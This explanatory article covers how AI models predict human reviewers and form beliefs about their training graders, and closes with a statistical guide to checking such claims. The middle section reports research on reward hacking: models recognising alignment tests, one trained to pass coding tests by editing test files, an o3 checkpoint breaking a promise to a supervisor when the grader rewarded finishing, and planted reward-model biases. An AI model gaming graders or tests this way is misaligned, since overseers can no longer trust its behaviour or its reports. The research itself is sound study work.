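| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human or AI author | 45 | 1.5% |

The models favoured texts with the labels "educated", "2025" and "human". The labels affected other judges less. On the stories, the date label shifted GPT-4o's judgments by 16 points and the education label by 8, but GPT-4o almost never mentioned either label. Labels for the author's sex had little effect on any of the models.

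The explanations could also overstate the influence of a label. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity and the texts answered factual questions, 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned the label, although swapping the labels shifted the model's choices by only 3 points.

The shifts were larger on average for short stories, where the models mentioned the labels less and a date is harder to defend as a criterion. Considering the date may be reasonable for a factual answer, since a 1950 account of genetics is probably obsolete. The experiment used 100 pairs of texts of each kind, and the judges are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Still, an automated judge's written feedback may not list everything that affected the score.

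### What criteria and past reviews support

Published criteria set out the questions a reviewer has to answer, and models seem good at turning these into likely objections. Żurawicki and colleagues extracted the individual weaknesses from human reviews of 2025 papers and checked how many also appeared in the models' reviews. GPT-5 covered 93% of them. It also listed about 10 weaknesses per paper, compared with 5 to 6 in a human review, so the writer would get most of the real objections along with several that nobody would raise. Such a list is useful for improving a draft, but it doesn't predict what any one reviewer will say.

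Knowing what a reviewer will object to isn't enough to predict the score either. Guo describes a prize-winning paper that four models rated. All four identified the same mismatch between the abstract and a later section, but their ratings on the four-point scale were 4, 4, 3 and 2. Much of the disagreement between reviewers may arise because criteria usually state what matters but not how much it matters.

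A model can learn something about a reviewer's own weighting from her past reviews if it can compare them with other people's. Suppose again that three of her four past reviews ask for a shorter opening. If 70% of reviewers ask for this, a typical reviewer would have about a 65% chance of asking for it in at least three of four reviews. Her reviews would then support "she will probably ask for a shorter opening", but not "she dislikes long introductions more than most". If only 20% of reviewers ask for it, that chance falls to less than 3%, and the evidence for a personal dislike would be fairly strong. This assumes that the papers she reviewed had introductions of ordinary length, since three very long ones would explain her comments just as well.

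Even with good records of a reviewer's past reviews, a model has only the reasons she wrote down. It can infer which complaints she tends to make and, if the scores are included, how harsh she is compared with others. From four reviews it can't determine whether the introductions lowered her scores, or how she will weigh a slow opening against an argument she admires. If the writer has none of her reviews, which is normal when reviewers are anonymous, the model can still offer the criteria, the common complaints and a rough ranking of drafts, but these would be the same for any other reviewer.

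## What models in training come to believe about their own graders

A model has no contact with the writer's reviewer, but in training it had a great deal of indirect contact with other evaluators, the graders that scored its answers. Although it rarely sees these graders, it can form grader-beliefs, which are correct or incorrect assumptions about what a grader rewards. "Belief" here means something in the model that shapes its answers as if the assumption were true, whether or not models have minds.

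### How scores can teach a model to think about scoring

In a typical coding exercise, the model reads a task, reasons in writing and produces a program. The training software then checks the program with tests that the model can't see, and adjusts the model's parameters according to the result. The model never reads its score, but the kinds of reasoning that tend to come before high scores become more common.

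Suppose a model makes eight attempts at sorting a list of names. In four of them it considers that hidden tests might include an empty list, and three of those four pass. Only one of the other four passes. Training that favours attempts scoring above the group's average will therefore make thoughts about hidden tests more frequent. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect training to encourage this kind of reasoning widely, because working out what the grader rewards raises scores on many different tasks.

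Training can strengthen the thought even if it is wrong, because the score depends only on the program. For example, perhaps no test uses an empty list, and the extra care happened to fix a different bug.

Correct beliefs about the grader have an advantage, because a model that guesses the tests correctly will pass more of them. A different grader would have produced a different model, whereas a different reviewer would not. A model's beliefs about its grader can therefore have a real basis, at least on tasks that resemble its training.

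Scores can also shape a model without giving it any beliefs about its grader. For example, training on raters' choices can make a confident tone more common even if nothing in the model represents the raters. Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a model has formed such beliefs. When a grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to satisfy the grader acts just like one that aims to satisfy the developer.

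### Reasoning about graders in o3

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of checkpoints (saved copies) of its o3 model. The checkpoints came from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more capable, before any safety training. The researchers looked for written reasoning about scoring or oversight that the task did not mention. They call this "metagaming", a term for using knowledge from outside a tabletop game to decide what to do in it.

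Metagaming became more common during training, both in ability tests and in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model recognised it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. Metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth. More recent training runs showed similar growth.

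The boundary of metagaming is rather vague. If someone asks for a program that will pass certain tests, thinking about the tests is part of the job, as it would be for a human programmer. The percentages therefore depend partly on what OpenAI's automatic monitor counted as metagaming.

OpenAI's definition doesn't require the model to be right. A model could recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following every instruction. In one scenario, the late checkpoint speculated that the scoring system, which it had not seen, might use a language model to judge believability, classify the answer mathematically or look for certain keywords. It used words such as "maybe" and "may", so these ideas were closer to labelled guesses than to confabulations.

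The model also used the word "Redwood" strangely. The evaluator METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but attributed the test to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, or to another organisation. According to OpenAI, this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In five alignment tests, it used the word more often than "OpenAI". It also came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often for oversight outside the scenario. A reader who takes "Redwood" literally could therefore attribute false beliefs to the model that it never had.

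Later training did not consistently remove the reasoning. The table shows how often it appeared in three alignment tests of the late checkpoint and OpenAI's released o3.

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Safety logs with readings above the permitted limit | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Questions on which a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% |

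OpenAI does not yet know whether the fall in the second row means the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing it down.

In ordinary use, this reasoning was very rare. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns with the public. The two samples involved different models. People checked only the cases that OpenAI's system had flagged, so the real rates could be higher. The model showed no awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

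The study also tested whether the checkpoints could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Later checkpoints were not significantly better at this than earlier ones, even though the model had come to mention alignment tests ten times as often over the same period. The evidence is limited, but the model seems to have thought more often about being tested without getting better at recognising tests.

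### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives it, as one model's false account of how it added 36 and 59 showed. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured the effect on the models' behaviour.

They did so by training models on thousands of invented blog posts, memos, news articles and papers that treated a false claim as fact. One such claim was that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, to for-loops, which add items one at a time. The documents described the grader's preference but never showed a model acting on it, so the models being trained had no behaviour to copy.

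Teaching a model this claim alone would prove little. If the model then wrote more comprehensions, it might be serving the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like them. The researchers therefore trained two copies. For one copy, the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and for the other copy these preferences were reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, defines the result as follows:

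grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences, and negative for one that followed users' preferences over the grader's.

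The team applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and to a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its scoring, which had learned to pass coding tests by changing the test files. On short Python tasks, the grader gap averaged 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 for the trained version across three opponents (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law). Against users alone, the gap rose from 29 to 83 points. The average rose much less, from 2 to 15 points, in a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

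Comprehensions and loops are equally acceptable, so the team also tested a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The rates for this test are the share of attempts in which an o3 checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Grader gap |
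|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any documents, so almost all of the change came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. One explanation is that it already acted as though graders reward finished tasks, which would be a sensible belief after many coding exercises. The experiment doesn't confirm this, and the researchers suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general.

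In one transcript the team selected, the late checkpoint justified its use of single quotation marks by writing, "I know from training details that RLVR uses style consistency metrics". RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. The claim was false and came from the invented documents, so by the definitions used earlier, the model was misinformed rather than confabulating.

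To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measured gaps matched whom each model had learned to please. On three harder tests, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on average, possibly because the ordinary gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

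The evidence of growth over training comes from a single o3 run and mostly from short programming tasks. The team also had to revise its documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. A gap of zero in a new model could therefore mean that the model isn't influenced by the grader's preferences, or only that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

### Fifty-two biases learned from documents

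Anthropic researchers had already shown that a model can act on claims about graders that it has only read. They trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and encouragement to vote, then trained it to exploit them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

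After training the model on the documents, the researchers began a second stage. They paired answers that exploited many biases with answers that exploited few, and trained the model to prefer the former. They held out five biases by removing every example in which one of them could have applied, so the model could learn about those five only from the documents. The second stage still made the model exploit these five more often, which a test with 100 prompts per bias confirmed.

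The documents alone don't explain this result. The second stage rewarded the model for exploiting the other biases, so it could learn that acting on such claims earns reward. The form of training also mattered. A model trained only on the high-scoring answers, without the low-scoring ones for comparison, did not extend the behaviour to the held-out biases in the same way.

When an automated questioner asked the trained model about its odd habits, the model attributed them to reward-model biases and cited a December 2024 University of Oxford study that appears in the synthetic documents. The explanation was partly right, since the researchers had rewarded those habits, but the citation would have sounded just as convincing if they hadn't.

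In both experiments, a model's behaviour followed a claim about a grader that came only from text. Ordinary training text also contains a lot of discussion of how developers score models, some of it probably wrong or out of date. This discussion could give a model beliefs about graders that are not based on its own graders, though neither experiment measured how much it affects ordinary models.

### Guidelines that are not in the task

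Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same parameters, looks for beliefs about graders that a model doesn't write down. The researchers studied coding exercises from training, using a somewhat different version of the model from the released one. A second program translated the model's internal numbers at 50 random points in each transcript into short English descriptions. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader.

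Most of the awareness was what Anthropic calls nominal, meaning the model only registered that something would grade its work. In exploitative cases, the model appeared to consider how the grader would interpret its actions. Both kinds became more common over training, especially the nominal kind, and mainly in exercises that Anthropic had classed as easier to exploit. The translating program's output can include invented details, so the researchers checked it against a simpler measurement of the same internal numbers, and the results broadly agreed.

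They also used a monitor that searched only the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that were not in the task. These references became more common too, although the monitor flagged far fewer transcripts than the internal method did. This is the most direct evidence that models in training may confabulate about their graders. In the reviewer example, the model would similarly refer to "the journal's rule on introductions" when the writer has supplied no such rule.

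But a guideline that is missing from the task may still be part of how the grader scores answers. If a grader consistently rewards programs with short comments, a model could learn this from its scores and then refer to a "guideline" on comments that it never read. The model would be right about what the grader rewards even though it gave a false source. The monitor checked references against the task, not the grader's criteria, so it can't distinguish these cases from pure invention.

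A further experiment indirectly suggests that some of the model's beliefs about its grader were right. When the researchers weakened the internal patterns linked to grader awareness, the model remarked less on its own good conduct, announced less often that it was following instructions, and flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls. Its scores from the training grader also fell, which probably wouldn't have happened if its beliefs had nothing to do with what the grader rewarded. The experiment doesn't show which beliefs were right.

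Anthropic found little grader awareness when its own staff used the model for real work. Højmark and colleagues note that in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The training data review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes grader awareness that the model puts into words.

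### Pursuit or habit

Some researchers and users doubt that models' everyday quirks come from trying to please a grader. They think many are habits that once scored well and now appear whether or not they are useful. Their main evidence is that the quirks are hard to stop. A model can agree that a user dislikes a stock phrase, explain accurately why it is annoying, and then use it again a paragraph later. A model that was working out how to satisfy a judge ought to stop using the phrase, because a judge who read the conversation would see that the user was unhappy.

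That argument is good but not decisive. A user's complaint is weak evidence about what a training grader rewards, so a model optimizing only for the grader might ignore it. The contrastive experiment is a better test because it directly changes the model's belief about the grader. A fixed habit of writing for-loops would produce the same number of loops in both copies. For the model trained to exploit its scoring, the copies differed by 86 points, which rules out that explanation.

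One of OpenAI's tests also counts against the idea that models reason about tests out of fixed habit. In one version, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its release, and in the other, that scoring below it would. The model was told in both versions that it was in a test. Its reasoning about the test increased over training only when a high score would block its release, so the reasoning depended on the model's incentives.

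The Fable 5 results support both sides. Weakening grader awareness made the remarks about good conduct rarer, so they were not entirely automatic. But rewriting training tasks to look more like real use also made the remarks rarer, while grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else about the tasks must have been prompting many of the remarks.

Both explanations can be true of the same model in different settings. Højmark and colleagues treat the pursuit of reward as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and accept that a model can exploit its scoring through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests. People who emphasise habits can also accept the results on coding tasks that resemble training. The remaining dispute is over how far models pursue reward in ordinary conversation, where the contrastive method has not been tried.

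A model that tells every author to shorten the introduction might believe that graders reward this advice, or it might be repeating a habit from training. An author who saw only one answer couldn't tell these explanations apart.

### Whether the beliefs are correct

Neither side of this dispute has measured how often models' beliefs about their graders are correct. The contrastive experiment can't show this, because it replaces a model's beliefs with false ones and measures how far its behaviour follows them. Evidence that models act out of habit doesn't show it either, since a habit that once scored well may involve no belief. Predictions of human reviewers' scores are better tested for accuracy, because researchers have compared thousands of them with real reviews.

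Højmark and colleagues say that models can be mistaken about whether a grader is present and what it rewards, and that analyses of written reasoning suggest this happens. They expect further training to reduce these mistakes in most cases, but give no error rate.

Developers could measure how accurate a model's beliefs about its graders are. They have the tests, scoring instructions and reward models, so they could ask the model what each grader rewards and compare its answers with the actual criteria. The comparison would need a baseline, because a model that says "passing the tests" for 100 coding graders and is right about 90 may only know what coding graders usually reward. A fairer test would use pairs of graders with different criteria for similar tasks and check whether the model's answers differ in the right direction.

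A correct answer about what a grader rewards does not always show that the model knew anything about the grader. The Fable 5 system card describes a simulated pharmacy with no pharmacist on duty and a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model called this a "classic agentic safety test" and guessed that it checked whether the model would notice the danger, stay within its authority and alert someone. A sensible assistant would probably do these things without thinking about a grader, and a reasonable grader would probably reward them.

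Being highly accurate about its training graders would also not make the model accurate on the writer's question. The journal's scoring procedure was not part of the model's training, so the model could not have learned from its own scores whether the journal gives more weight to originality or to clarity.

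## How to test a model's claims against your own records

Someone who repeatedly sends work to the same evaluator can check a model's claims about that evaluator against past responses. A freelancer may have years of an editor's replies, a researcher a folder of reports from one journal, and an applicant a list of funding decisions. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide what to count before looking at the results and to accept that a small record often gives no clear answer.

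### From a claim to a prediction that could fail

If a model tells a freelancer that a magazine editor "prefers short submissions", the freelancer should first ask what the claim is based on. A useful answer names something the freelancer can look up, such as a published interview or an earlier message in the conversation. If the model replies that editors are busy people, the claim is a guess based on editors in general. If it names an interview that doesn't exist, the claim has no known basis.

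Asking a model for the basis of a claim works better after it has answered, because a request for reasons can change the answer. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that between a fifth and more than a third of models' main choices changed when the models were asked for a rationale first.

Next, the freelancer has to make the claim specific enough to be proved wrong, by deciding what counts as short, which outcome matters and which submissions to include. A cut-off of 800 words would do, as long as the freelancer picks it without checking which pieces the editor accepted.

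| Who is testing | What the model says | A prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | "She prefers short submissions." | She accepted a larger share of pieces under 800 words than of longer ones |
| Researcher | "This journal weights originality above clarity." | Reviewers' overall scores follow their originality scores more closely than their clarity scores |
| Applicant | "This funder responds to personal stories." | Applications that opened with a personal story won funding more often than the rest |

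The researcher needs reviews that score each criterion separately. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) presents a method that uses such scores to estimate how evaluators weigh criteria. Using reviews from ICLR 2026 and a simplified model of peer review, it estimates that nearly 16% of decisions would change if all reviewers combined the criteria in the same way. A journal may therefore have no single weighting for a model to describe.

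Next, before opening the records, the freelancer writes down the prediction, the method of comparison and the result that would count against the claim. Scientists call this preregistration. It guards against p-hacking, which *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes as tuning an analysis until a test reaches statistical significance.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu et al., 2026) measured how often models report false effects when they analyze data. The researchers gave 11 models data from experiments in which the treatment had no effect. A sound method would report an effect about 5% of the time. When the models could revise their analysis over ten rounds after seeing the results, they reported one 11.1% of the time. When the researchers fixed the analysis of each batch of data before revealing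 its outcomes, the rate was 6.8%, close to the 7.5% for the models' first attempts.

Under that rule, the outcomes of one batch can still improve the analysis of the next. A freelancer can likewise use old decisions to lower the cut-off from 800 words to 600, as long as the new cut-off is tested only on later decisions.

The records used for the test also have to stay out of the conversation. If the model has seen which pieces the editor accepted, its claim may fit them only because it describes them. The freelancer should ask in a new conversation, with no files attached and any memory feature switched off.

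Finally, the freelancer needs the editor's base rate for comparison. A model may not account for it unless someone provides the figure. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026), a model without extra training predicted whether people would play or skip a recommended item. It predicted "play" three times as often as "skip", although the two were equally common in the data.

### Twelve acceptances against eight

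Suppose the freelancer has sent this editor 40 pieces, with the following results.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Long | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 20 | 20 | 50% |

A gap of 20 percentage points looks large. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if length made no difference. Imagine writing "accepted" on 20 cards and "rejected" on another 20, shuffling them, and dealing 20 cards to the short pieces. The probability that exactly k of those cards say "accepted" is

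P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 20 − k) / C(40, 20)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An even split of ten and ten comes up in 24.8% of deals, and a split of eleven and nine, in either direction, in another 40.9%. The remaining 34.3% of deals have a gap at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value, about 0.34. Free online calculators will produce it from the four counts.

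Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If 20 of 40 pieces were accepted, a 13 to 7 split of those acceptances would not be significant (p = 0.11), but a 14 to 6 split would be (p = 0.026).

The editor may still have a preference despite the p-value of 0.34. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 points in favour of long pieces to 50 points in favour of short ones. The result is also about 2.2 times as likely if her true rates are 60% and 40% as if both are 50%. A freelancer who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 69%. This weak support for the claim may be reason enough to prefer the shorter of two equally good drafts, but not to cut a piece that needs the space.

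The record is too small to do much better. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For true rates of 60% and 40%, a standard formula gives the number of pieces needed in each group for 80% power at the 5% level:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.5 is the average of the two rates. Fisher's test is slightly stricter than this formula assumes and needs roughly 107 in each group. Even with 97 in each group, a freelancer who sends the editor 20 pieces a year would need almost ten years to collect them. With only 20 in each group, the test would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time.

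Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer cases. If the editor accepted 80% of short pieces and 20% of long ones, 10 to 13 of each would be enough. A personal record can therefore reveal a strong aversion, but it is usually too small to reveal a mild preference.

### Testing twenty rules at once

A model can easily produce 20 rules in one answer, such as that the editor likes short pieces, questions in titles, or submissions on Tuesdays. If none of the rules is true and the freelancer tests each one independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

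With a record as small as this one, the chance is somewhat lower. A rule needs a split of 14 against 6 to pass Fisher's test, which happens by luck only 2.6% of the time, so about 40% of freelancers testing 20 such rules would find at least one that passes. That is still far too many, especially since the rule that passes is the one a freelancer will remember and repeat to colleagues.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 rules, each would need a p-value below 0.0025, and the gap in this record would have to be 16 against 4. Testing only one or two rules, chosen because they would change what the freelancer does, is usually better. The freelancer could also use the old record to pick the most promising rule and then test it only on new submissions.

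The same caution applies to published comparisons. Lee measured how often models blamed the text or the set-up after learning that they had guessed a writer's age wrong. DeepSeek V4 did so in 3 of 114 sessions and the other five models combined in 1 of 489, which gives a p-value of 0.023. Only four sessions in total showed this behavior. If Lee singled out DeepSeek because it had the most, correcting for the six possible comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.14.

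### Why not let the model look for the pattern

Pasting in all 40 decisions and asking the model what the editor likes is unreliable, because models can report patterns that aren't in the records. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 lists of patients in which those who took a treatment recovered exactly as often as those who did not. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the right answer was always 0. GPT-4o-mini's average rating was 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 33. These are old models, and some of the error may come from their avoiding the lowest possible rating.

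Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) also tested newer models in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. In one task, a model read 26 statements about members of one community and 13 about members of another, then chose a teammate from one of them. For both communities, 69% of the statements described good behaviour. People chose the community with fewer statements 46% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 12% of the time. In a similar task about companies, GPT-5.2 chose the company with fewer statements 43% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split.

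Choosing the larger community may be reasonable, since more statements make its good record a little more certain. But GPT-5.2 usually chose it even when its members behaved slightly worse (67% good behaviour against 69%). When both communities had the same number of statements, it usually chose the one with the better record. Similarly, if a freelancer has sent an editor twice as many short pieces as long ones, and the editor accepted both at the same rate, a model might infer from the higher number accepted that the editor prefers short pieces.

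A model can choose an unsuitable statistical test. *Fisher-R1* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 detected extreme values in a data set but still used linear regression, which led to a false discovery. Current models can calculate Fisher's test, so the freelancer can make the four counts by hand, name the test and leave the calculation to the model.

### Forecasting the next ten decisions

A test on future decisions avoids some of these problems, because nobody can fit a claim to results that don't exist yet. Before sending each piece, the freelancer gives it to the model in a new conversation, asks for the probability that the editor will accept it, and writes down the number. Once the replies are in, the Brier score measures how good the forecasts were:

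Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and lower scores are better. Suppose the model forecasts an 80% chance of acceptance for each of ten pieces, and the editor accepts five. Each acceptance adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and each rejection adds (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. The total is 3.4, which divided by ten forecasts gives a score of 0.34. This is worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

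If the freelancer knows the editor's acceptance rate, the comparison should use it. If the editor accepts 30% of submissions, a forecast of 30% for every piece will score about 0.21. A model that scores 0.23 would beat the 50% forecast but do worse than someone who knew only her acceptance rate.

Ten decisions can be enough to show serious overconfidence. If every piece had really had an 80% chance of acceptance, five or fewer would have been accepted only about 3% of the time. But these decisions can't show whether the model can distinguish good prospects from poor ones, because it assigned every piece the same probability. A model that had assigned 80% to the five accepted pieces and 20% to the five rejected ones would have scored 0.04.

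Real forecasts are unlikely to be that good. *Style over Substance?* reports a Brier score of 0.215 for a model reviewer on conference papers, compared with 0.250 for a constant forecast. The researchers had first used known decisions to convert the model's ratings into probabilities, which a freelancer with a short record can't do well. An advantage that small would not show up reliably even in fifty decisions. Recording your own forecast beside the model's is still useful, since in practice the choice is often between the two.

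### Placebo checks

A freelancer can check a model's claim by removing or changing the information the claim supposedly depends on, much as a placebo in a medical trial shows how patients do without the active ingredient. These checks need no record of decisions and take only a few minutes.

**An invented evaluator.** The freelancer asks the same question about an invented editor at a similar magazine. As with the invented reviewer described earlier, getting the same answer for both editors suggests that the model is repeating a general rule.

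The question should be worded the same way for both names. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) built over 62,000 non-existent terms, events and works from parts of real ones. Six small open models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what one of these meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. "Have you heard of this editor?" is therefore an easier test than "What does this editor dislike?"

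If the model answers about the real editor but not the invented one, it may just recognise the real editor's name. Declining to answer about both isn't conclusive either, since Jung and Gonen found that models that abstained more on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones.

**Swapped names or records.** If the freelancer has given the model comments from two editors, they can swap the editors' names and ask again. If the model still makes a claim about the same name, the claim comes from something other than the comments, perhaps a stereotype or the editor's reputation. A claim that the model now makes about the other name depends on the comments, although the model may have misread them.

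A stronger version of the test replaces one editor's whole record with another's and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (2026) did this with users of a recommendation system, and ranking scores fell by 30% to 43%. But the replacement histories matched the originals only in length, so they probably also covered different kinds of product.

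Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much the choice of replacement records matters. Their model sorted news articles into categories with the help of a user's earlier articles. Replacing those with a random user's articles lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and the category labels alone, without any article text, reproduced 86% of that gap. The loss was 3.6 points with a similar user's articles and 0.9 with a synthetic history that matched the user's topics. For users who had not appeared in training, the loss from a similar user's history was too small to distinguish from zero. The freelancer should therefore swap in the records of an editor who handles the same kind of work. Otherwise a drop in accuracy may only mean that the model learned what the magazine covers.

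**The opposite outcome.** The freelancer tells the model in one new conversation that the editor accepted a piece, and in another that the editor rejected it, and asks why each time. The model may say in the first that the piece's brisk opening suited the editor's taste, and in the second that the piece was too slight for her. If both explanations are equally detailed, neither is evidence that the model knows her reasons. The model's predictions could still be right, since an experienced colleague could probably explain either outcome too.

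Separate conversations matter because a model can notice a contradiction by rereading its own words. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models choose the better of two answers and then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the first reply contained the choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a similar test, 50 people missed 91% of the swaps, and some justified a choice they had not made.

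The freelancer can also ask the model whether the editor would prefer the short version to the long one, then ask separately whether she would prefer the long version to the short one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models can give contradictory answers to such pairs, each with coherent-looking reasoning. If the model says yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers, like identical answers from repeated sampling, show that the claim is stable but not that it is true.

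### When the record itself misleads

Following the model's advice changes the records you would use to test it. A freelancer who believes that the editor prefers short pieces will stop sending long ones, so every later comparison will compare new short pieces with old long ones. By then the freelancer may write better, or the editor may trust the freelancer more. Either change would make short pieces succeed more often, even if length had no effect.

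The evaluator can also change partway through the record. Suppose the magazine's old editor accepted 20% of submissions and its new one accepts 60%, regardless of length.

| | Old editor | New editor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pieces accepted | none sent | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Long pieces accepted | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 |

The totals are the same as in the worked example, but neither editor cares about length. Fisher's test can't detect this because it only compares the totals. The freelancer has to compare pieces that went to the same editor in the same period, which shrinks an already small sample.

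Accepted and rejected pieces can also differ in many ways besides length. Short pieces may be mostly news items, which magazines need every week, while long ones may be essays on subjects the magazine has already covered. The difference in acceptance rates may also come entirely from how the freelancer counts missing replies, for example if silence counts as a rejection for long pieces but is left out for short ones. The freelancer can prevent this by writing down one rule for missing replies before looking at the records.

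Pooling your records with other freelancers' gives you a larger sample, but it mixes writers of different skill. Pooling across evaluators mixes their tastes, and evaluators disagree so much that a pattern across ten of them may not match any single evaluator's preferences.

### When to randomise and when to ask

The freelancer can avoid most of these problems by preparing a short and a long version of each piece, then tossing a coin to choose which one to send. Topic, season and skill no longer determine the length, so they tend to balance out over many pieces. The toss has to come after both versions are ready, or the freelancer might put more work into the one being sent. Tossing separately for each editor also makes sense, so that a change of editor can't produce the whole difference.

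Randomising is worth the effort when decisions are frequent, each one matters little and both versions are good enough to send. A newsletter writer testing subject lines can reach thousands of readers in a week. A freelancer who alternates two styles of pitch letter might collect enough replies in a few years. Randomising makes little sense for someone who applies for one large grant a year, because the sample will never be large enough and deliberately sending the weaker version could lose them the grant.

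Asking the evaluator often takes less work. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that people are poor at identifying their own reasons, but they can be fairly good at predicting how they will react to a particular thing. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation website that asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. For 551 of these forecasts, the member later rated the film.

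| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Put two films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member's own | 0.69 | 72% |
| The website's recommender | 0.34 | 56% |
| Recommenders the researchers trained | 0.54–0.59 | 64–67% |

The trained recommenders were worse than members at ordering films, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they did as well or better on old films with many ratings. Members' forecasts about other films couldn't replace a forecast about the film in question. This suggests asking the editor "Would you want this story at 600 words or 1,500?" instead of "What do you like?"

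The main obstacle is getting an answer. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts. Those who answered and later rated the film had presumably chosen to watch it, so they may have been unusually good at predicting their own reactions. An editor may give a polite answer or not want to commit herself. The writer can't ask an anonymous reviewer, though the journal's editor may be willing to explain the criteria.

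### How far supplying records helps

The freelancer can give the model some of the records and keep the rest for testing. Several studies have tested how well models infer a person's preferences from past choices, and they found modest gains.

Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, gave eight models five of a person's past ratings of films, books or recipes and asked them to predict the next one. Adding the text of the person's reviews improved the ranking of predictions in all 24 combinations of model and data set. Pairing the ratings with other people's reviews made predictions worse, so the models were using the content of the reviews. Reviews of particular items also helped more than a general description of the person's tastes, which fits the earlier evidence from digital twins that relevant records matter more than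 a fuller description of the person.

For books and recipes, the models predicted a person's ratings less accurately than that person's average past rating did. Most people gave nearly everything in these data sets a high rating, so there was little variation to predict. On films, where ratings varied more, OpenAI's o3 was more accurate than the person's average.

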